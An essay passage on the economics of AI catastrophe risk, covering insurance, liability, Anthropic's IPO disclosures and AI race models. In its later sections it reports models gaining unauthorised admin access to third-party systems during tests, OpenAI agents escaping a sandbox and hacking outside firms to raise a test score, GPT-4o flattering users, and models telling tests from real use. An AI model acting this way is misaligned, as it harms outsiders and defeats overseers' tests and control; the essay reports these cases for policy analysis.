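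An insurer that covers losses from cyberattacks has a reason to demand precautions. It can refuse to cover a careless company or charge it more, much as fire insurers charge less for buildings with sprinklers. Since it sees many claims, it may also know better than its customers which precautions work.

*Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021), a Royal United Services Institute study by Jamie MacColl, Jason Nurse and James Sullivan, concluded that cyber insurance had so far done little to improve security. Insurers were competing for new customers, had limited data on losses, and asked them only general questions about their precautions.

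Insurers raised their prices after heavy ransomware losses. In the last quarter of 2021, American companies paid on average 130% more for cyber insurance than a year earlier, according to the broker Marsh. Insurers also began to insist on measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and many companies adopted them to obtain cover. It is less clear how much this reduced successful attacks, since companies that qualify for insurance were probably more careful to begin with, and others adopted the same measures because they too feared ransomware.

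Even a perfect insurer would correct only part of the problem, because it bases premiums on the claims it expects to pay, which cover the customer's own losses and its legal liability to others. In the earlier example with φ = 0.1, the premium would reflect the maker's expected loss of $1 million but not the $9 million that falls on others. Insurance can therefore help a company see what is in its own interest, but it cannot make the company pay for harm for which it isn't legally liable. It may even add to that harm if the insurer finds it cheaper to reimburse a ransom than to pay for a long recovery.

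Insurers also try to avoid the largest losses. After NotPetya, several refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. Merck had claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. In May 2023, a New Jersey appeals court rejected the insurers' argument because the exclusion referred to military action. The insurers still fighting the claim settled in January 2024.

By then, insurers had rewritten their policies. Since March 31, 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. Many policies also exclude failures of shared infrastructure such as the power grid or the internet. An insurer can survive many unrelated claims because only some of its customers suffer losses in any one year, but a single event that hits most of them at once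 could bankrupt it.

Insurance is least likely to cover the losses that spread furthest. The company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost America's 500 largest companies, not counting Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would pay only 10% to 20% of it. Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber policy when attackers struck in 2025, so no insurer had a financial stake in its security.

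### How long the corrections took

Each delay in the table starts from an event that made that kind of harm obvious. For Mirai, the event is the attack on Krebs's site in September 2016; for breach notification, the theft of California's state payroll records in April 2002; and for liability, the ILOVEYOU worm, which spread to millions of computers in May 2000.

| Correction | Took effect | Delay |
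|---|---|---|
| Quarantine for Mirai at one European provider | By June 2017 | 9 months |
| California's breach-notification law | July 2003 | 1 year 3 months |
| California's password law | January 2020 | 3 years 3 months |
| Britain's password law | April 2024 | 7 years 7 months |
| EU duty to report exploited flaws | September 2026 | 10 years |
| EU duty to sell secure products | December 2027 | 11 years 3 months |
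| Breach-notification laws in all 50 US states | 2018 | 16 years |
| EU liability for defective software | December 2026 | 26 years 7 months |

The starting dates are a matter of judgement. If we count from Mirai instead, liability took just over ten years. The provider was fastest because it already had a quarantine system for infected computers and needed no new law. California acted quickly both times, but its breach law only required companies to send notices, and its password law required little that careful manufacturers were not already doing.

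The European design duties require the most of manufacturers, but they exempt products sold before December 2027 unless the maker substantially modifies them. In 2031, fifteen years after Mirai, a five-year-old camera sold in 2026 could still join a botnet.

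## How much of the cost of an AI catastrophe would fall on its developer?

A frontier developer has far more to lose from an accident than the maker of a cheap camera. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. At the end of that day it was worth about $1.75 trillion, and its rival SpaceX was worth about $1.95 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). After a serious accident, a developer could owe damages, lose customers, and lose permission to train or sell its models. Its share price would reflect all of these losses, so counting a fall in the price as well would count them twice.

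The developer's φ doesn't depend on whether the victims receive any of this money. A developer that expects to lose its customers to a rival has a reason to be careful, even though the victims would get nothing and the rival would gain.

Customers react most to harm they suffer themselves. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that market forces add to legal pressure when accidents hurt a company's own customers, but provide too little discipline for catastrophes that hurt others. Still, a developer that caused a catastrophe would attract much more attention than a camera brand whose products joined a botnet. CrowdStrike's share price, for example, fell sharply after its faulty update.

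A developer can also lose government business for reasons other than causing harm. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the dispute began when Anthropic refused to agree that the government could use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The company is challenging the designation in court. Because the penalty followed a restriction on use, a developer could conclude that caution also costs money.

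So far, few rules could take away a developer's permission to operate before an accident happens. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

### Could the victims win damages?

In the United States, people harmed by an AI system could sue its developer under tort law, which covers harm to strangers as well as customers. To prove negligence, they would have to show that the developer took too little care and could have foreseen the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects foreseeability to be a problem, because an AI agent acting on its own may do harm in ways that are hard to predict. It also warns against accepting that developers can accurately predict the benefits of their systems but cannot predict the harms.

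If a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards and helping to build a weapon, the developer could also argue that the user's deliberate act broke the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the deaths. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow that defence only if the trick was sophisticated, since a developer could otherwise benefit from having weak safeguards. As with hacked software, the argument is weak when the crime was foreseeable.

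Developers' records may help the victims. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that courts accept a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses as evidence that it knew of a danger or could have foreseen it. The paper compares developers to tugboat operators, who had a duty to listen for weather warnings once radios were available, regardless of industry custom. By the same reasoning, a developer that has safety logs has a duty to act on them.

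Anthropic has told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The risk of litigation could discourage a company from looking for dangers or writing them down. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues instead that thorough documentation would reduce the liability of responsible developers. Both effects are plausible, since the same report can show that a company was careful and that it knew about the danger. Tests can also miss a danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and a developer with clean test results could argue that it had no warning.

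Victims could instead claim that the system was a defective product, or ask a court to take away profits that the developer made unjustly at their expense. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes both possibilities but finds no established legal doctrine for failures of autonomous agents. The second remedy depends on what the developer gained, which may be much less than the harm. Kedrosky's *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had operating losses of more than $700 million in the first half of 2026, so a court might find little profit to take.

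Even a successful lawsuit would not cover all of the harm. American courts generally reject negligence claims by strangers whose losses are purely financial, much as the new European directive does. Victims abroad may need an American court to hear their case or enforce a foreign judgment. People who would have lived decades later cannot sue, and if humanity went extinct, there would be no one left to sue and no court to hear a case.

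### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it may owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects safety. In its example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. The other $70,000 has no effect on that person's decisions, even if the court is certain to award it.

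This distorts two decisions. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant even if it is not worth the risk to society, and may then spend too little on safety. For a frontier developer, the equivalent decisions are whether to train or release a model and how much to spend on aligning it. Shavell (2005) modelled individuals instead of companies but expected many of the conclusions to apply to companies too.

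Limited liability has the same effect on shareholders, who can lose the value of their shares but not their homes or other savings. Dari Mattiacci (2003) lists it, along with legal caps on damages, as a reason someone may be able to cause more harm than they can compensate. Companies can sometimes limit their liability further by putting a risky activity into a subsidiary with few assets.

How much a court could take from a developer depends on what the developer has left after a catastrophe. Anthropic held $112 billion in cash and equivalents and another $19 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026, according to Kedrosky, but the company is raising money to spend it. Most of its $1.75 trillion market value reflects profits that investors expect, and a catastrophe could wipe out much of that value before any court could sell the business.

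The victims might have to share the developer's remaining assets with its suppliers and lenders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that some of these contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that a missed payment could trigger defaults elsewhere.

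A government rescue would reduce the developer's loss further. Economists call the effect of expecting such help "charity hazard", and Trout lists it among the distortions that insurance might correct. Jaguar Land Rover's loan guarantee raised the same concern on a much smaller scale.

### From a $1 billion accident to extinction

Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster costs $5 trillion and that at most $500 billion can be taken from the developer. Then φ, the developer's share of the cost, is at most 0.1. In the basic model, if the developer spends anything on safety, the remaining risk is at least ten times the socially optimal level.

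The table applies the same limit to a smaller accident and to human extinction. The extinction figure counts $1 million for each of the 8.2 billion people now alive and excludes everyone who might have been born later. Many people would reject putting any price on a life, but a higher value would only make φ smaller.

| Illustrative event | Total loss | Most the developer can lose | φ at most | Risk chosen, compared with the optimum |
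|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained accident | $1 billion | $1 billion | 1 | The same |
| Disaster | $5 trillion | $500 billion | 0.1 | At least 10 times |
| Extinction | $8,200 trillion | $500 billion | 0.00006 | At least 16,400 times |

The developer can easily pay for the $1 billion accident, so its φ depends on whether the victims can prove their case. The risk of damage to its reputation could even make it more careful than society needs. If Anthropic's shares fell by 1% after such an accident, its owners would lose $17.5 billion, far more than the victims would.

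For the $5 trillion disaster, the answer depends heavily on the limit on the developer's losses. If Anthropic lost only its $131 billion in cash and short-term investments to a court judgment, and nothing else, φ would be about 0.03 and the company would choose a risk 38 times the optimum. If its owners lost the entire $1.75 trillion, φ would be 0.35 and the risk would be 2.9 times the optimum. So a very valuable company may have a strong but still insufficient incentive to prevent a disaster of this size.

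For extinction, even $500 billion overstates the developer's financial loss, because nobody would collect damages and there would be no stock market for its shares to fall in. Apart from the danger to the developers themselves, they would lose nothing that they would not already lose in a smaller disaster.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing the $5 trillion disaster if the developer spends nothing on alignment, and each $1 billion spent removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The best amount for society would be $3.9 billion, which would leave a risk of 0.02%. A developer with $500 billion to lose would stop at $1.6 billion and leave a risk of 0.2%. Its own expected loss from the disaster would then be $1 billion, and everyone else's would be $9 billion.

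If the disaster cost $50 trillion, the developer would still spend $1.6 billion, since it could lose no more than before. The best amount for society would be $6.2 billion. The dollar gap grows slowly because the model assumes that each further billion removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. That assumption is too optimistic if the later steps in alignment are harder, or if nobody yet knows how to take them.

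### Why uncertain liability has a different effect

A developer that can pay for the harm in full but expects to escape liability three times out of four expects to pay a quarter of the harm on average, so its φ is 0.25 for an accident of any size. If the harm doubles, its expected payment doubles too. But once the harm exceeds everything the developer owns, further harm does not increase what it expects to pay.

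This matters most for safeguards that limit damage instead of preventing accidents, such as a reliable way to shut down a model that has started doing harm. If such a safeguard reduced a $5 trillion disaster to $1 trillion, it would save society $4 trillion. A developer that could pay in full but expected to escape liability three times out of four would save $1 trillion on average. A developer with only $500 billion to lose would save nothing. Dari Mattiacci found that the effect of being judgment-proof depends largely on the kind of precaution.

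*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) likewise distinguishes injurers who cannot pay from those whom victims never sue, and disputes the common view that the two affect prevention in the same way. A frontier developer might avoid being sued, and might be unable to pay in full if it were. If it had a one-in-four chance of having to pay, and could pay at most $500 billion, it would expect to pay 2.5% of the cost of the $5 trillion disaster (φ = 0.025).

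### Would a negligence rule solve the problem?

Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Under strict liability, more care only lowers the chance that a company will have to pay, while under negligence, meeting the required standard of care removes the liability altogether.

In the $5 trillion example, suppose the law requires the socially optimal $3.9 billion of alignment spending. A developer that ignored the standard would spend $1.6 billion and face an expected penalty of $1 billion, for a total of $2.6 billion. It would still ignore the standard, because complying would cost $1.3 billion more.

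A developer with more to lose would take the required care. If A is the most the developer can lose and L is the total loss, taking less than the required care costs it [ln(k·p₀·A) + 1]/k, while the required care costs ln(k·p₀·L)/k. The two are equal when A = L/e, or about 37% of the loss. For the $5 trillion disaster, the developer would need at least $1.84 trillion at stake, slightly more than Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading. With $500 billion at stake, a negligence rule would produce the right level of care for disasters of up to about $1.36 trillion, while strict liability would produce too little care for any disaster above $500 billion.

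As in Varian's model, a court applying a negligence rule must know how much care is enough. Factory boilers have established standards, but researchers still disagree about which alignment methods work. Shavell pointed out that a negligence rule also doesn't limit how often a company takes the risk, because a company that meets the standard pays for none of the remaining harm. It therefore engages in the activity too much, even if it could afford to pay. A careful developer might still train and release more models than society would want.

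Insurance could in principle cover the losses that a developer cannot pay, but the developer has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of coverage spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. For a developer with $500 billion at stake that insures fully against a $5 trillion disaster, that share is nine-tenths.

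### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first describe the risks to its business in an S-1 filing. In its S-1, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic says that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them as weapons or let them operate with high autonomy. According to Nolan, the filing acknowledges that this concern exists even within Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

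Investors who read these warnings still bought the shares, which closed 17% above the offering price on the first day. They may have considered Amodei's estimate much too high, but the price might not have been much lower even if they had believed it. Extinction would make every company's shares worthless, so an investor could not avoid that loss by choosing a different company.

Most of the risks in the filing are less extreme. Mills reports, for example, that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to third parties during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it found to gain administrator access, collected more login details, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. The owners of the systems, like the online shop attacked using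 insecure cameras, had not agreed to take part.

Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, could cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that insurers might lack expertise as well as money. Anthropic has reasons to be cautious in a legal document, and the filing gives no estimate of the loss. Still, the warning suggests that Anthropic expects some losses to be too large for anyone to compensate in full.

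Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the filing describes these harms only as costs that might reach Anthropic. It doesn't estimate what the company's products could cost everyone else, or how much of that might eventually fall on shareholders. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", and points to a register of 103 AI risks, compiled with Oxfam, that records who bore the costs. In one entry, a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged a person in the Netherlands.

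A prospectus is meant to inform investors, so the omission alone does not show that Anthropic ignores outsiders. But the criticism identifies a gap in what companies must disclose. Readers cannot calculate φ even from 69,800 words on risk, 30% of the filing, because the filing gives neither the total expected loss nor the part that would fall on others.

Anthropic has a legal reason to consider the costs that would fall on others. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This allows directors to spend more on safety than the basic model predicts. However, Delaware law lets shareholders, but not outsiders, sue to enforce this duty. Chakravorti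 also complains that Anthropic's reports on the duty describe efforts instead of results.

Anthropic's risk disclosures are difficult to compare with those of other developers. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 38 in SpaceX's. Length is a poor measure of candour, but Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to include such existential warnings, which implies that SpaceX did not go as far when it went public in June. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI's offering is not expected until 2027, so investors cannot yet compare its prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic understated the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

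### The cost of delay

Damages are uncertain and may be years away, but a developer bears the cost of caution immediately. Anthropic says in its filing that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if tests show that the model needs more work, and warns that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. The company has already postponed training a new model to strengthen its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The delay protected the public from a stolen model, but it also protected Anthropic's own property, so it is weak evidence of how the company would treat harm that falls only on others.

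Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's account, or about $5.6 billion a month. Suppose delaying a model by a month costs a tenth of one month's revenue, or $560 million. If the company can lose at most $500 billion in a catastrophe, the delay is worthwhile for the company only if it reduces the chance of that catastrophe by at least 0.11 percentage points, or about 1 in 900. If the full loss to society is $5 trillion, a reduction of about 1 in 9,000 would justify the same delay. The threshold for society would be lower still if customers bought from a rival in the meantime, because the rival would gain some of what Anthropic lost.

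## Does sharing in the danger give competing developers enough reason to invest in alignment?

A camera maker survives attacks carried out with its cameras, but the people who run an AI company would die with everyone else if their system caused human extinction. An estimate of φ based only on a company's possible financial losses leaves out this personal risk. If developers are in as much danger as the public, they may have as much reason to be careful.

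A fuller version of this objection, from online debates about AI risk, adds the benefits. Developers would share in the higher incomes and medical advances that AI might bring, so their own interests already reflect much of society's potential gains and losses. On this view, a well-informed developer has no special reason to be reckless. One that takes too much risk has probably misjudged it, because it is hard to predict what a widely used AI system will do over decades. The remedy would then be to study the risks, and taxing developers would not address the problem. Defenders of this view also argued that if companies wanted everyone to slow down but competition kept them from doing so alone, they would lobby for rules that bound all of them. The defenders saw no such lobbying.

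A developer's own people would be a tiny part of the total loss from extinction, but the developer could still value their lives at more than it could lose financially. A company's 5,000 employees would make up 0.00006% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Even if the company valued each of them a thousand times as highly as a stranger, its φ for extinction would be only about 0.0006. But if it valued a stranger's life at $1 million, it would value each employee's at $1 billion and all 5,000 at $5 trillion, ten times the $500 billion assumed earlier as the most a developer could lose financially. Fear of death could therefore lead developers to invest more in safety than fear of lawsuits would, though still far less than the social optimum. A selfish person may also accept some risk of extinction in return for large benefits, a trade-off that the economist Charles Jones has tried to quantify.

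Another reply is that a developer gets a larger share of the gains from haste than of the danger. A cure for cancer helps people no matter who builds the system that finds it, but the profits go mainly to the company in the lead, and a company that falls a few months behind may go bankrupt. Slowing down may also only let a rival take the lead, without removing the danger.

### A payoff table

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth $200 billion. If they take equal care, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one rushes, it has a 90% chance. Each developer that rushes adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. The table gives developer A's expected result for two values that A might place on avoiding the catastrophe, counting the lives of its owners and staff.

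| Developer A | Developer B | A's result if a catastrophe costs A $1 trillion | A's result if a catastrophe costs A $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Rushes | Careful | $130 billion | $80 billion |
| Careful | Rushes | −$30 billion | −$80 billion |
| Rushes | Rushes | $0 | −$100 billion |

If a catastrophe would cost A $1 trillion, A does better by rushing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both rush and expect to end up with nothing, although each could have had $100 billion if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If a catastrophe would cost A $2 trillion, A does better by being careful whatever B does, and the objection holds. A's best choice changes at $1.6 trillion, where five percentage points of extra risk cost A as much as the $80 billion it expects to gain by rushing. In both cases, A's choice doesn't depend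 on the loss to the rest of the world.

The $2 trillion case also assumes that A's rushing adds to the risk even when B rushes. Suppose instead that the risk is five points whether one developer rushes or both do, because only the first system to arrive can cause the catastrophe. If B rushes, A gets $0 by rushing and loses $80 billion by being careful. If B is careful, A still does better by being careful. Both developers rushing and both being careful are therefore stable outcomes, and A should be careful only if it is more than 80% sure that B will be.

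*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, describes responsible development as a collective action problem of this kind. A company that cuts safety spending to move faster gains on its competitors, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety spending. The paper lists five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a larger gain if everyone does, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse result if everyone cheats. The danger of extinction mainly affects the last of these, so it helps but may not be enough.

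Drug companies also gain from being first, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought this was probably because regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for their makers. They also acknowledged that being first may matter less than people assume, because a company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Companies have less reason to rush when the advantage of being first is smaller.

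### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would choose. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

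All the teams share in the danger, and if there is no enmity between them (e = 0), that is enough reason for each to take full precautions. A team that cut its precautions would only make a disaster more likely, so full safety by everyone is stable. With some enmity, a team has something to gain from winning.

Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, the cut lowers its expected payoff by ε. Balancing these effects, each team chooses s = μ/(e·n), or full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1.5 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%.

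If everyone's capability is public, the leading team only has to keep the second from overtaking it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, since the second team would have to give up all its precautions to catch up. Such a narrow lead means a 70% chance of disaster. In the intermediate case, where each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes more risk to make up for its weakness. The formulas in the paper give these average risks for μ = 1.5:

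| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Less enmity between teams also makes it safer, while adding teams makes it more dangerous in these examples. But extra teams reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning, because a weak team taking desperate risks is then less likely to win.

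### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that the size of a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone. Two players are deciding whether to deploy an AI system that would give the winner everything. The system is aligned with probability π, the prize is V, deployment costs I, and a catastrophe would cost each player D. The player that deploys first expects

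π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

and the other expects −(1 − π)·D. The catastrophe appears in both results, so it disappears when a player subtracts one from the other to decide whether leading is better than following.

For example, suppose the system has a 90% chance of being aligned, the prize is $150 billion, the cost is $90 billion and D is $1 trillion. The leader expects to lose $55 billion and the follower $100 billion, so each player prefers to lead. If D doubles, the expected losses rise to $155 billion and $200 billion, but leading is still better by $45 billion.

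In this example, a player deploys as soon as the prize reaches $100 billion. Deployment is worth the risk to that player only if the prize is at least $211 billion, and worth the risk to both players together only if it is at least $322 billion. Tan calls the range between $100 billion and $211 billion the "suicide region", and this region widens as D grows. The $322 billion threshold includes only the two players' losses, so including third parties would raise it.

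The incentive to lead is stronger if each player thinks its own system is the safer one. If a player gives its own system a 90% chance of being aligned and its rival's 80%, leading is worth another $100 billion to it, an amount that grows with D. The people most afraid of a catastrophe may then be the most eager to lead. Tan gives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as examples of leaders who have justified competing partly on such grounds, though at most one of them can be running the safest company.

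The weak point in Tan's result is that it assumes a race nobody expects to stop, in which a follower's rival always deploys at once. If the rival would wait too, the choice is between losing $55 billion and losing nothing, and D matters again. Tan accepts that a player who could verify that its rival was far behind would go back to weighing the danger. The paper also cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned system would outweigh the advantage of being first.

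### Can greater danger slow a race?

When competitors can watch and respond to each other, the size of the danger does matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, regardless of what the firms do. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm's capabilities exceed the level that safety allows, and it would end both firms' profits.

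Whether firms race or keep pace with safety depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as profitable as it is under the actual, changing risk. In one illustration, a firm's own progress raises its profit twice as much as its rival's progress lowers it, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the effective hazard is below 0.5 per unit of time, the firms race. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping pace with safety are stable. Above 1, a permanent race is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does.

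This supports the objection when the technology is very dangerous. But the firms in the model care only about their own profits, so a hazard too low to slow them down could still be much too high for everyone else. Between the two cutoffs, both may keep racing even though each would prefer that neither did. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival races earns 0.3396 times its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing.

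Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger, but in their model each team chooses once and cannot react to the others. Transparency is more likely to help if developers can still respond to what they learn.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons why three competing companies might go too fast. Each company takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and each improves its chance of winning a commercial prize by arriving early. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field.

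| What drives the three companies | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both reasons | 18 months | 75% |
| Only the neglected danger; speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither; one rule sets the same pace for all | 69 months | 6% |

Sharing in the danger would thus slow the companies a great deal if arriving early did not help them win the prize. If they counted the whole danger but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%, so each problem makes the other worse. The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and chose the strength of the competition so that companies would devote half their computing power to capability research. The common rule maximises the companies' joint profit, so it also ignores losses to outsiders.

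*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices followed their position in the race rather than the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. This fits Tan's model better than Fudenberg and Koh's, but the participants' lives were not at risk.

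### Alignment that customers pay for

In most of these models, safety only slows a developer down, but some alignment work makes the product better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed that people preferred answers from an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions over answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A company that wants to sell AI models therefore has a strong reason to invest in this kind of alignment, even if it doesn't care about outsiders.

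Customers can also like a product that isn't good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much. Early tests had suggested that users liked the update, as the company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI reversed it partly because many people noticed the flattery and complained.

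Customers cannot notice a fault that appears only when a model is much more capable or when its input contains no sign of monitoring, so preventing the fault has no effect on a developer's sales until it causes a catastrophe. Trout argues that frontier developers neglect the research needed to investigate such risks, and cites a growing number of reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports show that the companies hurried, but not how much testing would have been enough.

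Misuse can also harm people other than the customer. Microsoft argued in 2018 that governments and companies could use facial recognition to violate privacy or suppress political speech. Askell and colleagues explain that if a company is not liable for such harm, safeguards may cost it more than they benefit it. Microsoft asked for regulation that would require the whole industry to invest in safeguards.

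Some alignment work also makes a product more attractive to customers. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Few customers would want an agent that breaks into other companies to complete a task, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to correct this behaviour, and the correction also protects outsiders. How much this commercial incentive protects against a catastrophe depends on whether methods that work on today's visible faults still work on more capable systems.

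### Who pays for alignment research, and who has to use it?

Published alignment research is close to a pure public good, since any rival can read the paper and use the method. Developers are therefore tempted to free ride. In the earlier example of a $5 trillion disaster, a developer with $500 billion to lose spent $1.6 billion on alignment. If four such developers could use each other's research, they would still spend only $1.6 billion in total, because each would stop once the total reached that amount. If they agreed to act as one, they would spend $3.0 billion, which is still below the social optimum of $3.9 billion.

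A developer could stop rivals from free riding on its alignment research by keeping its methods secret, and it has a commercial reason to do so when they improve its product. But secrecy would leave rivals' systems more dangerous, and the developer would share in that danger. Methods that matter only in a catastrophe give a developer little commercial advantage, so a company that worries about extinction should be most willing to publish them, but it also has the least commercial reason to develop them.

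Better safety methods may also encourage developers to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same pace, but they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%.

A published method helps only if developers use it. Whether the least careful developer determines the risk depends on which of Varian's three cases applies. Discovering a method is a best shot problem, since one success is enough for everyone, but using it can be a weakest link problem if any one developer could cause the catastrophe. The race models differ on which developers determine the risk. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, Fudenberg and Koh count only how far the most capable firm is ahead of safety, and Gan adds up the danger from every company.

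A careless developer that is far behind may therefore add little danger at first. The danger grows when it catches up, or when the leaders cut their precautions to stay ahead of it. Developers also disagree about how great the danger is. Sharing in the danger does not restrain a developer that does not believe in it, so the least worried may move fastest without intending to take a larger risk than the others.

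### What developers and their staff say about acting alone

An individual employee can do little to slow the race. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who usually favours free markets, argues that a researcher who quits will be replaced, so quitting reduces the danger only by the difference in skill between the two. Companies might therefore keep building dangerous systems even if everyone involved understood the danger and would accept less wealth to reduce it. One reader objected that this does not excuse a chief executive, who controls far more of the company's resources. A chief executive who valued survival and believed the danger was near could move staff and money from capabilities to safety.

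Chief executives sometimes act alone. According to Axios, Altman said the escape of OpenAI's agents had forced the company to pause its training, and later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. But the effect of one company's restraint depends on its rivals. In Gan's model, when one of the three companies slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to only 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three.

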